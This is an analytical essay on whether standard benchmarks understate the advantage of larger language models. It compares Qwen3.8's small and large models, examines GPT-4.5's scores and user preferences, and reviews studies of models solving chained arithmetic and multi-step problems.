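Contest mathematics falls in between. The newer, smaller model is 0.8 points ahead on AIME 2026 but 3.6 points behind on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament. Both contests have so few problems that neither difference means much.

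The table has too little data to draw conclusions about human languages or long documents. Its only test of a human language other than English is C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, on which the larger model leads by 93.0 to 91.4. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, not human ones. The table includes no tests of long documents.

### Two sizes of Qwen3.8

Alibaba made a fairer comparison possible in August 2026, when it released two open-weight models of the same generation. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, with 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. The larger model therefore has 89 times as many parameters in total and 3.5 times as many per token, so it is larger by either count. (Alibaba has since brought out Qwen4-Max, which also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but, as Stan (2026),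 in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported, kept its weights closed.)

The table combines scores from the separate model cards that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published for the small and large models. The large model's scores are for Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted product built on it. The table also includes Qwen3.7-Max, the previous flagship, whose size is not public.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Gap between the Qwen3.8 models |
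|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 33.4 | 31.3 | 53.4 | 20.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 21.6 | 56.6 | 14.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 47.2 | 55.9 | 13.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.8 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 12.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks passed) | 20.4 | 11.8 | 27.0 | 6.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 6.0 |
| CoWorkBench | 70.7 | 64.6 | 74.8 | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 89.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 3.4 |
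| IFBench | 79.5 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 3.3 |
| QwenSWEBench | 79.0 | 63.4 | 80.7 | 1.7 |

JobBench consists of professional tasks, and CoWorkBench consists of long office tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine. DeepSWE and QwenSWEBench test software engineering. In NL2Repo-Bench, a model has to write a whole project from a description.

The large model scores higher in every row. It also leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 86.6 to 73.0, but Alibaba ran the small model with the Terminus harness and the large one with Claude Code. Changing the harness can move a score by ten points or more, so that gap is weak evidence of the effect of model size.

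Even within programming, the gap between the two Qwen models ranges from 1.7 to 14.4 points. The smallest gap is on QwenSWEBench, which Alibaba built and does not publish. Qwen3.8-27B beats OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol on QwenSWEBench, 79.0 to 73.5, but loses to it on DeepSWE, 42.2 to 73.0. Perhaps QwenSWEBench resembles the tasks on which Alibaba trains its models, or perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol works poorly in the harness Alibaba chose. Either way, a near tie on this test is weak evidence that the two Qwen models program equally well.

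SWE-bench Pro is a more useful test here because both generations have results for it. The large model trailed by 0.3 points in the Qwen3.5 pair and led by 6.0 in the Qwen3.8 pair, more than three standard errors. The large Qwen3.5 model had fewer active parameters than the small one, while the large Qwen3.8 model has more. That would explain the change if active parameters matter most for coding, but the larger difference in total size between the Qwen3.8 models could also explain it.

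The order of the rows depends partly on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. On GPQA-Diamond the gap is only 3.4 points, but the small model makes nearly one and a half times as many errors as the large one, about the same ratio as on JobBench, where the gap is 20 points. The GPQA-Diamond gap amounts to about seven questions, though, and could easily be luck.

The small model may also have learned from the large one. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Qwen3.8-27B a distilled descendant of the larger model. Neither model card confirms this. If it is true, the gap between two models trained separately might be larger.

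### Independent scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines them into its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general questions. The tests are mainly in English, so the index doesn't settle the question about languages either.

Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the small model "truly astonishing" because it was one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis has since switched to harder tests. On the new version, the small model scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*) and the large one scores 34 (Artificial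 Analysis, *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*), so the gap has grown from 6 points to 14.

The wider gap suggests that the older index understated the large model's advantage, but it has two other possible explanations. The new score belongs to a September update of Qwen3.8-Max, so the large model had some extra development. The new index contains different tasks as well as harder ones, so the wider gap could reflect new skills in the index rather than a better measurement of the old ones. Raschka (2026) warns that a change in score between versions can come from the tests rather than the models.

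Reasoning length, at least, probably doesn't distort the comparison much. A user on Qwen's Hugging Face page complained that Qwen3.8-27B reasons at great length by default, which raises its scores, while its model card omits the number of tokens it needs. The complaint has some merit, since the model scores 20 on the new index at its highest reasoning setting, 16 at its lowest and 10 with reasoning off. But the large model wrote even more, using 151 million tokens across the whole index to the small model's 128 million. Because it also has more active parameters, it used roughly four times as much computation to write its answers.

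Meta's Muse Wonder and low-cost Muse Ember are a second pair from one developer, but comparing them is less informative because Meta has published neither model's size. Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task, so it is probably much smaller, but price also depends on profit margins and on how much a model writes. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Wonder at 44 and Ember at 36. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a score of 37 for the model that Wonder replaced, so Ember is one point behind Meta's previous model and eight behind its current one.

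### What changes when generation is held fixed

Qwen3.8-27B, like Qwen3.6-27B before it, beats an older flagship. It outscores Qwen3.7-Max on seven of the ten tests in the table, including DeepSWE by more than 20 points. It doesn't beat Qwen3.8-Max on any of them, and it trails by more than 14 points on DeepSWE. The small models' wins over large ones are therefore mostly due to newer training.

That training may explain why the effect is so strong in agent work. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the large model by trial and error on tasks lasting up to several days, with many different harnesses. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on one test of office work, while Qwen3.7-Max took 14. If older models stop too early, a newer one can overtake them by learning to keep working, even with far fewer parameters. The same training would add little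 to a model's factual knowledge, and Qwen3.8-27B still trails the older Qwen3.7-Max by 10.6 points on HLE.

Within the same generation, the large model's advantage in programming ranges from nothing on SWE-bench in the Qwen3.5 pair to about 14 points on DeepSWE and NL2Repo-Bench in the Qwen3.8 pair. A new small model may still be a better choice of coding assistant than an old large one, but that isn't evidence that size has stopped mattering, because the two models also differ in generation.

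## GPT-4.5: a very large model with modest scores

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest model. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, then the company's standard model. Yet o3-mini, a probably far smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, beat GPT-4.5 on contest mathematics, science questions and one of two programming tests. Many users still thought GPT-4.5 was the most intelligent model they had talked to, and much of the argument about hidden advantages of size comes from this case.

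OpenAI expected the mismatch. On the day of the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On GPT-4.5*, a survey of early reactions. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), added that academic benchmarks don't always reflect how useful a model is.

### Estimates of its size

OpenAI has not published the parameter count of GPT-4.5, but its prices suggest a very large model. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists them as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, wrote that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation in pretraining as GPT-4. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict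 text.) The version number is consistent with this. According to Lockwood's notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said in a talk that each whole number stands for a hundredfold increase. Half of that step on a logarithmic scale is tenfold.

The researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a post in his newsletter, that the tenfold increase came from five times the parameters and twice the data. lennxa's *GPT-4.5*, a blog post, quotes him at greater length, including his estimate of 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, about 600 billion of them active. Lambert also mentions rumours that GPT-4o has as few as 60 billion active parameters. If both numbers were right, GPT-4.5 would have about ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4o, but Lambert stresses that his estimates have large error bars.

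GPT-4.5 may have used less than ten times as much computation as GPT-4o, because GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* thought it plausible that GPT-4.5 used only three to four times as much computation as models like GPT-4o.

### "Big model smell"

Users who liked GPT-4.5 said it had "big model smell". Rob Haisfield, one of the users Mowshowitz quotes, meant that it was smart, wise and creative in ways that other models weren't. Others praised its knowledge of obscure topics, its humour, its taste in writing, and its tendency to answer short messages briefly. The phrase therefore covers both knowledge and style, and only the knowledge is easy to test.

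The phrase seems to be older than GPT-4.5. Another LessWrong commenter recalled that when OpenAI replaced the original GPT-4 with the faster GPT-4 Turbo, users complained that the new models were losing their "big model smell" even as their benchmark scores rose. Haisfield similarly said that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had felt smarter than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Sonnet was more useful in practice. These people knew which model they were using, so their recollections show that the belief was common but not that it was true.

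A sceptical commenter on the same page objected that nobody had needed "taste" to see earlier improvements. When GPT-4 came out, the commenter had quickly found puzzles that it solved and GPT-3.5 failed, whereas fans of GPT-4.5 were posting ordinary answers and claiming that these felt better. Karpathy remembered GPT-4's release differently. He had taken part in a hackathon to find prompts on which it beat GPT-3.5, and clear examples were hard to find. Like GPT-4 then, GPT-4.5 seemed to him a little better at everything.

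Users may also mistake a pleasant personality for intelligence. Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that developers can easily make a model feel smarter by making it more pleasant. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with new techniques meant to improve its grasp of nuance and make its conversation more natural, so some of what users noticed may have nothing to do with the model's size.

### The scores

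The table shows OpenAI's own results. MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 languages other than English, and "high" is o3-mini's longest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 37.1% | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| MMMLU | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
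| GPQA | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o in every row. Its scores look modest only compared with those of o3-mini, which leads by 8 points on GPQA, 23 on SWE-bench Verified and 51 on AIME.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that are easy to understand but hard to answer from memory. Each model's score and hallucination rate add up to nearly 100%, so the hallucination rate appears to be the share of all questions the model answered wrongly, and the remainder the share it declined to answer. GPT-4.5 declined only 0.4%. The reasoning model o1 scored 47% with a hallucination rate of 44%, so it declined 9%. GPT-4.5 therefore hallucinated less than o1 because it knew more answers, and it guessed almost every time it didn't know one.

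The 24-point lead over GPT-4o is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 had stored more facts. One would expect this of a larger model, since capacity for facts grows in proportion to parameters. Newer training data can't easily explain the lead, because both models' data end in October 2023, according to Willison. The system card, a safety report published with the model (OpenAI, 2025), has a similar result from PersonQA, a set of questions about people. GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, o1 55% and GPT-4o 28%.

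The system card also reports the exam scores by language. GPT-4.5 leads GPT-4o by 0.9 points in English, where both score close to 90%, by 4.6 in Bengali and by 6.1 in Yoruba. It makes 8% fewer errors in English, 23% fewer in Bengali and 16% fewer in Yoruba. So the English test understated the gap, in both points and errors. But o1 beats GPT-4.5 in all 15 languages, including by 7 points in Yoruba, so reasoning training helped more on these questions than whatever GPT-4.5 gained from its size.

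### Why two coding tests disagree

On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini succeeds 1.6 times as often as GPT-4.5. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, GPT-4.5 succeeds three times as often as o3-mini.

SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. In some tasks the model has to write the code, and a program then operates the finished application in a browser to check that it works. In the others the model reads several freelancers' proposals for the same job and has to pick the best one. The Diamond set is worth $500,800, of which GPT-4.5 earned $186,125, GPT-4o $138,750 and o3-mini $89,625.

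GPT-4.5 earned most of its money on the choosing tasks. It passed 44% of them, worth $144,500, but only 20% of the writing tasks, worth $41,625. OpenAI gives no such breakdown for o3-mini, but GPT-4.5's results imply that slightly more than half of the tasks are choosing tasks. Even if o3-mini failed every writing task, its overall score of 10.8% means that it picked the right proposal in only about 21% of the choosing tasks. Choosing tasks, which SWE-bench doesn't include, therefore account for at least 12 of the 22 points between the two models.

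Judging other people's proposals may depend more on broad knowledge of software, which would favour a large model. The results of the other reasoning models in the system card are consistent with this. GPT-4.5 scored only slightly higher than o1 on SWE-Lancer, and OpenAI's deep research agent, which also uses a reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 on both kinds of task. So reasoning training doesn't seem to lower SWE-Lancer scores, and the model that did badly was the one OpenAI labelled "mini". This evidence is only suggestive, because the models' sizes aren't public.

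Something may also have gone wrong in o3-mini's test. If each job came with four or five proposals, a model picking at random would roughly match o3-mini's best score. Set-up affects scores on SWE-bench too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* points out that o3-mini had scored 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified in its own system card, not 61.0%. Even the lower figure is 11 points above GPT-4.5's, so the order on that test is probably right. A third coding test, Aider's polyglot benchmark, gave the same order, with o3-mini at 60.4%, GPT-4.5 at 45% and GPT-4o at 23.1%.

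### What people preferred

People who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them might notice any advantage of large models that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63.2% of professional queries and on about 57% of queries in each of two other categories.

These numbers are hard to interpret because many questions have answers that are equally good. Suppose that GPT-4.5 is clearly better on a share d of questions and that testers choose at random on the rest. Its win rate is then

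d + (1−d)/2 = (1+d)/2

A win rate of 57% implies a d of 14%, and 63.2% implies about 26%. The results could therefore reflect either a large advantage on a minority of questions or a slight advantage on nearly all of them. Mowshowitz suggested adding an "about the same" button, which would help distinguish these cases. Nathan Labenz, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. OpenAI's announcement omits the number of testers and questions, and a company's tests of its own product deserve some caution.

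Karpathy's public poll went the other way. He posted five prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and asked his followers to vote. The older model, which was GPT-4o according to Willison and GPT-4 according to other accounts, won four of the five rounds. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the vote in the first three. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time, and TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a summary from a technology talk show, reports that he attributed the result to voters lacking "high taste".

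The poll labelled the answers only A and B, and GPT-4.5 wasn't always A, so voters couldn't favour it by name or position. But five prompts are far too few, however many people vote on them. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4.5 would win at most one of the five rounds about 19% of the time. Even if most voters would prefer GPT-4.5 on 60% of all such prompts, it would do that badly about 9% of the time. Karpathy also chose the prompts himself, and they all asked for humorous writing, such as a roast or a poem, so the poll couldn't have shown GPT-4.5's advantage in factual knowledge.

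Blaming the voters isn't convincing either. Mowshowitz, who liked GPT-4.5's writing, agreed with the voters in four of the five rounds. When he asked Anthropic's Claude to guess which model had written each answer, the guesses looked random. The sceptical commenter on LessWrong thought the answers in each pair were very similar and both bad.

A much larger vote, on Chatbot Arena, favoured GPT-4.5. Visitors to this public website compare anonymous answers to their own questions. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that the model entered in first place in most categories, with a clear lead in longer conversations. This is better evidence than Karpathy's poll, because the questions came from many people. But GPT-4.5 also came first in mathematics, even though o3-mini had solved more than twice as many AIME problems. Either the voters asked fairly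 easy questions, or they didn't check the answers carefully.

Developers can also train a model to win such votes. In April 2025 the Arena's organisers complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by Willison that tuning a version to come near the top had been "relatively easy", while the released version ranked lower. A preference vote can therefore show that people like a model's answers without showing that its size is the reason.

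### Three explanations

SimpleQA clearly shows GPT-4.5's advantage in factual knowledge, so it is only half true that the tests missed it. People who judged the model by its mathematics and coding scores were looking at the wrong tests. One user suggested at the time that a huge set of easy questions about niche topics would show the model at its best, and Li's later benchmark of obscure facts is close to that idea.

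The evidence for hidden advantages in other skills is weaker. Scott Wu, the head of the AI company Cognition, reported without giving figures that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar overall scores on Cognition's own coding benchmark, but that GPT-4.5 did better on tasks involving architecture and interactions between systems, while Claude did better on plain coding and editing. If he is right, a user whose work involves mostly the first kind of task would have good reason to prefer GPT-4.5 despite the similar scores. The researcher Ethan Mollick argued that OpenAI had missed an opportunity by publishing the usual tests instead of measuring idea generation and critical thinking, where he thought GPT-4.5 was strong.

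Whether GPT-4.5's advantage was small for the computation used to train it depends on what one expected. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said that ten times as much training computation had typically added about 10 points on GPQA. At that rate, doubling the computation would add only about 3 points. GPT-4.5 scored 17.8 points higher than GPT-4o and may have used less than ten times as much computation. According to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), an essay by Chow and Gross-Whitaker compared GPT-4.5's results with a curve on which scores rise by a fixed amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor, and the model scored about where the curve predicted.

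So GPT-4.5 followed the trend, at least on these tests. But a reader of the essay pointed out that developers improved the later stages of training between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, perhaps with these benchmarks in mind, so some of the gain may come from better training. Even if GPT-4.5 followed the trend exactly, many buyers could reasonably decide it was poor value, because it cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

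GPT-4.5's lack of reasoning training best explains its losses to o3-mini. It loses by the most on contest mathematics, where long reasoning helps most, and beats o3-mini on factual questions, where long reasoning helps little. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. On that estimate, reasoning training was worth about as much as the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

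The comparison with o3-mini is thus very weak evidence about the effect of size. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, the larger model, scores higher on every test. A proper experiment would give both models the same reasoning training, but OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. Altman had announced beforehand that it would be the company's "last non-chain-of-thought model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). There is some reason to think the larger model would have gained more from reasoning training. Chow and Gross-Whitaker, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, cite open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining.

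### Later models

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says this was mainly because extra reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve a model, and OpenAI couldn't yet expand that training enough to match a base model as large as GPT-4.5 without running short of time and of computers for experiments. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation again. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4.5 from the list of models in ChatGPT, according to gwern's *'GPT-4.5' directory*. These decisions show that a very large model without reasoning training was poor value in 2025, but not that its size added nothing.

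The two Qwen3.8 models come closer to the missing experiment because both have reasoning training, and the larger one kept its lead in coding. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o had behaved the same way, reasoning training would have raised both models' coding scores and left GPT-4.5 ahead.

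## Two easy problems chained together

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the gap between small and large models changes when easy problems are chained together. It used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which even some cheap models scored above 90%, and joined the problems in pairs so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Cheap models that had roughly matched expensive ones on single problems did much worse than them on the pairs.

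### How the pairs work

In one pair of problems from the new test, Compositional GSM, the model first has to work out how many of 27 unicorns are female and live in the Scottish Highlands. A third of the 27 live there, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, X, is used in the second problem as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, and the model has to find the size of Timothy's.

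The first answer is 27 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 6. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48. Neither problem is hard, and the only added step is using the 6 from the first problem in the second.

Hosseini and colleagues built 1,200 such pairs from GSM8K test questions. Each second problem had a solution written as a short program, so they could change one number and run the program to get the new answer. They kept the new answers to positive whole numbers close to the old ones, so the pairs need no harder arithmetic than the originals. To catch nonsensical problems, they collected 16 solutions to each altered problem from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and checked by hand any problem where fewer than four matched the program's answer. This may have slightly favoured those two models, which were also tested, because the check picked out problems they often failed to solve.

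### The reasoning gap

Suppose a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and a share S₂ of the altered second problems when it sees them separately. If chaining adds no difficulty, it should solve both problems in S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues subtract this expected score from the actual score on the pairs, S_comp, and call the result the reasoning gap:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

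A model that scores 90% on each half should score 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% on the pairs. If it scores 65%, its reasoning gap is −16 points.

The subtraction removes the ordinary compounding of errors. Two models that score 95% and 90% on single problems should score about 90% and 81% on pairs, so the gap grows from 5 points to 9, but Δ is zero for both. A negative Δ therefore means that a model does worse on pairs than expected from its single-problem scores.

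### What the cheap models lost

Every prompt contained eight worked examples in the same format as the test, which showed how to use the first answer in the second problem. Hosseini and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each pairing a model with a smaller or cheaper one from the same family. The smaller or cheaper models scored about the same as their counterparts on GSM8K, or slightly lower, but their reasoning gaps were 2 to 12 times as large. The contrast was striking for GPT-4o mini, which nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems.

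The "12 times" ratio is unreliable because it divides by an uncertain number. With 1,200 items and scores like those in the worked example, Δ has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so an expensive model with a measured gap of −1 could easily have a true gap of 0 or −3. The size of the gap in points is better evidence.

One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained specially for mathematics, scored above 80% on the competition problems in MATH but below 60% on pairs of school problems. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later measured it at 95.5% on GSM8K. At that level it should have solved about 91% of the pairs, so its gap was probably worse than −30 points. The 72-billion-parameter version had nearly the same GSM8K score but did far better on the pairs.

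This is good evidence that GSM8K understated the advantage of the larger models of 2024. Anyone choosing between the two Qwen models by their GSM8K scores would have missed a large difference in a closely related skill.

### What went wrong on the pairs

One possible explanation is that the small models had memorised GSM8K's answers. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by comparing scores on the original problems with scores on the altered ones, which had new answers. Most models scored about the same on both, so memorised answers probably weren't the main cause. The models could still have memorised the methods, since the wording barely changed. Entirely new problems, like those in GSM1k, are a stricter test.

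Distraction caused some of the drop in accuracy. The first problem doesn't depend on the second, yet several models solved it less often when the second followed it. They tended to miss details, such as the word "each" or the fact that an amount was per month.

The models also made mistakes on the second problem after solving the first correctly, even though they then only had to put a known number into a problem they could usually solve. When the first problem was present but the second didn't need its answer, scores on the second hardly fell. These mistakes therefore seem to come from using the earlier result, not just from having more text in the prompt.

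Hosseini and colleagues asked some models to write one Python function for the first problem and another for the second that called the first to get X. This generally raised scores on the pairs, and small models gained more in proportion. Running the code does the arithmetic and passes the first answer to the second problem, so the result fits the idea that small models had trouble with bookkeeping. The support is modest, though, because large proportional gains are easier from a low starting score.

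Carrying a result forward isn't hard in itself, at least for recent models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested chains of up to 128 simple rules, each pointing to the next, with no competing information. Most small and large models followed them reliably. The clearest exception was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which fell to 70% on the longest chains.

### Training for single problems

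Some of the reasoning gap comes from training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples of requests and good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Hosseini and colleagues compared models from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families before and after instruction tuning. In the small models, it raised GSM8K scores much more than scores on the pairs. In the large models, this pattern was mostly absent or reversed, even though the developers had used similar or identical data.

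A large model can develop the same weakness if it trains on one kind of problem for too long. Hosseini and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 further on GSM8K's practice problems. Scores on both tests rose at first. Between 100 and 400 training steps, the GSM8K score kept rising while the score on the pairs fell, so a developer who watched only GSM8K would have missed the decline.

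Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tried the opposite and trained a small model on chains. Their starting model, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single GSM8K problems. It should have solved 68.5% of pairs but solved only 35.1%. They explain the shortfall with a second factor, σ, for the skills that only chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results. If p is the accuracy on single problems, the accuracy on pairs is

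p² × σ

Here σ is 0.351/0.685, or about 0.51. The model failed on nearly half of the pairs we would expect it to solve given its single-problem accuracy.

Motwani and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Training on single problems raised its score on pairs only to 39.4%, while training on chains that grew gradually from one problem to five raised it to 58.5%. They built the chains from existing GSM8K problems, so they needed no new questions or solutions from a stronger model. The longer chains recovered 23 of the 33 points the model had been missing, though some of that gain may come from higher accuracy on single problems.

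This is evidence that small models have the capacity for two-step arithmetic. Much of the gap came from their training, and developers who trained small models mainly on single problems would not have noticed it. The result doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because Motwani and colleagues didn't give a large model the same training.

### Chains of facts

The models in the 2024 study are now outdated, and none of them was a reasoning model. Later studies used newer models and other kinds of chain.

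Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a related measure, the compositionality gap, in 2022. It is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it can answer both parts separately. They found that the gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models got larger, which contrasts with the results of Hosseini and colleagues.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the compositionality gap in newer models. One task gives a book's title and asks for its author's birth year. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the model has to identify the author, John Boyne, and then recall that he was born in 1971. Other tasks include adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, or finding the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. The ordinary models had to answer immediately, without writing down the intermediate step.

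On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Size helped less as the models grew, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning training also reduced the gap. DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of 41%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same number of parameters, had a gap of 31%. GPT-4o had a gap of 49% and o4-mini had one of 18%, although o4-mini is probably smaller. This is likely because a reasoning model can write down "John Boyne" and then answer an ordinary question about him. The DeepSeek comparison is cleaner, since OpenAI's models may differ in other ways. It also shows a smaller effect, perhaps partly because Khandelwal and Pavlick limited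 the reasoning to 2,000 tokens.

### Harder problems split into milestones

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues looked for the same weakness in harder mathematics. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking split each of 354 problems into intermediate results, which they call milestones. Each model attempted every milestone separately eight times, and passed a milestone if at least one attempt was correct. It then made eight attempts at the whole problem with no help, eight with a list of the milestones, and eight with the list and the correct answer to each milestone.

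Wang and colleagues counted a composition failure when a model passed every milestone but never solved the whole problem. This was the most common type of failure for all six models they tested, occurring on 33–48% of the problems. When they removed cases that looked like grading errors, the range was 24–37%.

In one example, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, solved both milestones of a problem in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times even when given both answers. Given the same answers, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts.

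The table shows results for four of the models. The other two are further-trained versions of the Qwen model. The last column is the number of composition failures divided by the number of problems on which the model passed every milestone.

| Model | Total parameters | Composition failures, of 354 | Share of problems with every milestone passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 billion | 171 | 56% |
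| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 118 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 171 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 125 | 47% |

The models' ranking doesn't follow their size. The Llama model failed as many problems in this way as a model with about a ninth of its parameters, and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.1, which is more than 30 times as large. Differences in training probably matter more here, although comparing four models from four developers can't rule out an effect of size.

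The high percentages call for some caution. Wang and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed despite solving all their milestones, so composition failures were bound to be common, at least for that model. Using each of the other models to choose the problems left the ranking broadly the same. The milestones also leave out the final step of each solution. If that step is hard, a model can fail the problem without any special difficulty combining results.

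Real composition failures are probably rarer than the headline figure suggests. The researchers gave 18 cases that they had judged to be genuine composition failures to Qwen3-8B, along with all the milestone answers. It solved 16 of them at least once, and five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. This doesn't prove that the original failures were bad luck, because a different model had produced them.

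### Small reasoning models

Pan and colleagues provide better evidence on size. They tested reasoning models on several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored each problem separately, so errors on one don't automatically count against the next. Their results include five model families with both a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows these models' scores on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The "together" scores are averages over prompts with three, five, seven and nine problems.

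| Family | 7B alone | 32B alone | Gap alone | 7B together | 32B together | Gap together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 93.0 | 94.6 | 1.6 | 66.8 | 89.0 | 22.2 |
| Light-R1 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 | 61.7 | 83.7 | 21.9 |
| OpenThinker2 | 93.8 | 96.2 | 2.4 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 6.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 77.8 | 83.2 | 5.4 | 62.4 | 78.9 | 16.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.0 | 92.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 | 82.9 | 50.4 |

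When two problems are chained together, the gap between larger and smaller models widens in every family, and the ratio of their errors usually grows too. The smaller DeepSeek model makes 1.3 times as many errors as the larger one on single problems and 3 times as many on chained ones. In the OpenThinker2 family, the ratio barely changes, from 1.6 to 1.7. Because the models within each family have similar training, this is fairly strong evidence that single-problem scores understated the advantage of size.

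But on the easy problems in GSM8K, the two DeepSeek models each lost less than half a point, even with up to 12 problems in a prompt. Some other 7-billion-parameter reasoning models lost much more, including one that fell from 91.7% to 77.8%.

Training can also outweigh size. When MATH500 problems were given together, S1.1-32B's score fell from 90.4% to 53.9%, well below that of the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Nemotron-Nano-8B scored 86.0%, only three points behind the DeepSeek model four times its size.

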